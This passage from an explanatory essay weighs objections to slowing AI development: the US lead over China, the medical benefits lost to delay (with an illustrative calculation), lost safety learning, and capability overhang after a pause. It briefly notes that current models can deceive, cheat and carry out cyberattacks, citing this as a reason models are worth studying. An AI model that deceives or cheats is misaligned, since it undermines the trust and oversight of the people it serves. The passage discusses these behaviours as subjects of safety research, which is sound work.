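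ChinaTalk's argument answers Sacks fairly well if the slowdown lasts months, or perhaps a year. It can't support a slowdown of many years, because that is far longer than any estimate of the American lead. Amodei wants any slowdown to come with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that China doesn't overtake the United States. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

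Lifland concludes that the United States and China will probably have to slow down together. He would have American companies pause their AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate with China. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The two governments have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but is not a way to verify limits.

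### The objection that delay wastes benefits

A slowdown also delays any benefits of more capable AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Much of the harm from a long delay would fall on people who would have lived longer with better medicine.

Limiting capabilities research would not necessarily reduce the benefits of existing AI. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% as capabilities research shrinks. Hospitals and laboratories could then use more of today's AI while they waited for better models. Leicht adds that people who want rapid progress may have reason to support a moderate slowdown, because a disaster could lead to a much harsher crackdown.

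Whether a delay is worth the remaining harm depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI would save a million lives a year. In a world of eight billion people, a one-year delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That reduction seems small, but a badly run slowdown might not reduce the risk at all, and could even raise it by handing the lead to a less careful developer. For this kind of reason, Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they recommend preparations that would be useful either way.

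### The objection that delay wastes safety learning

If researchers learn about safety mainly by studying capable models, a slowdown could leave them with nothing new to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research produced poor results before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments.

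Amodei largely accepts this about the past. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers could learn from today's models for a long time, because these models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. The experiments in which AI systems reduced ten known alignment failures support his view, since they did not require a more capable model.

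The objection still has some force for failures that only appear in stronger models, so the timing of a slowdown matters. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that a pause doesn't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. He prefers limits on research computing power that governments can tighten or loosen as AI develops. This is a good argument against using all the available delay at once, but it depends on governments being able to tighten the limits quickly, which is unlikely unless the logs and auditors are already in place.

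Progress might also catch up after a pause. If companies keep buying chips and finding better methods while they aren't allowed to train, they could make a sudden jump when the pause ends. That would leave people much less time to study each new level of capability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by the same progress all at once. AI Impacts doubts that progress would catch up fully, because impressive new systems attract more researchers to the field and a pause would interrupt that.

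Limits on AI development gain less time if capabilities jump when the limits end, and the size of that jump depends on what they cover. If a government only stops companies from starting large training runs, their researchers can keep improving the methods for the next one. A cap on all capabilities research would also slow those improvements, so capabilities would jump less when it ended.
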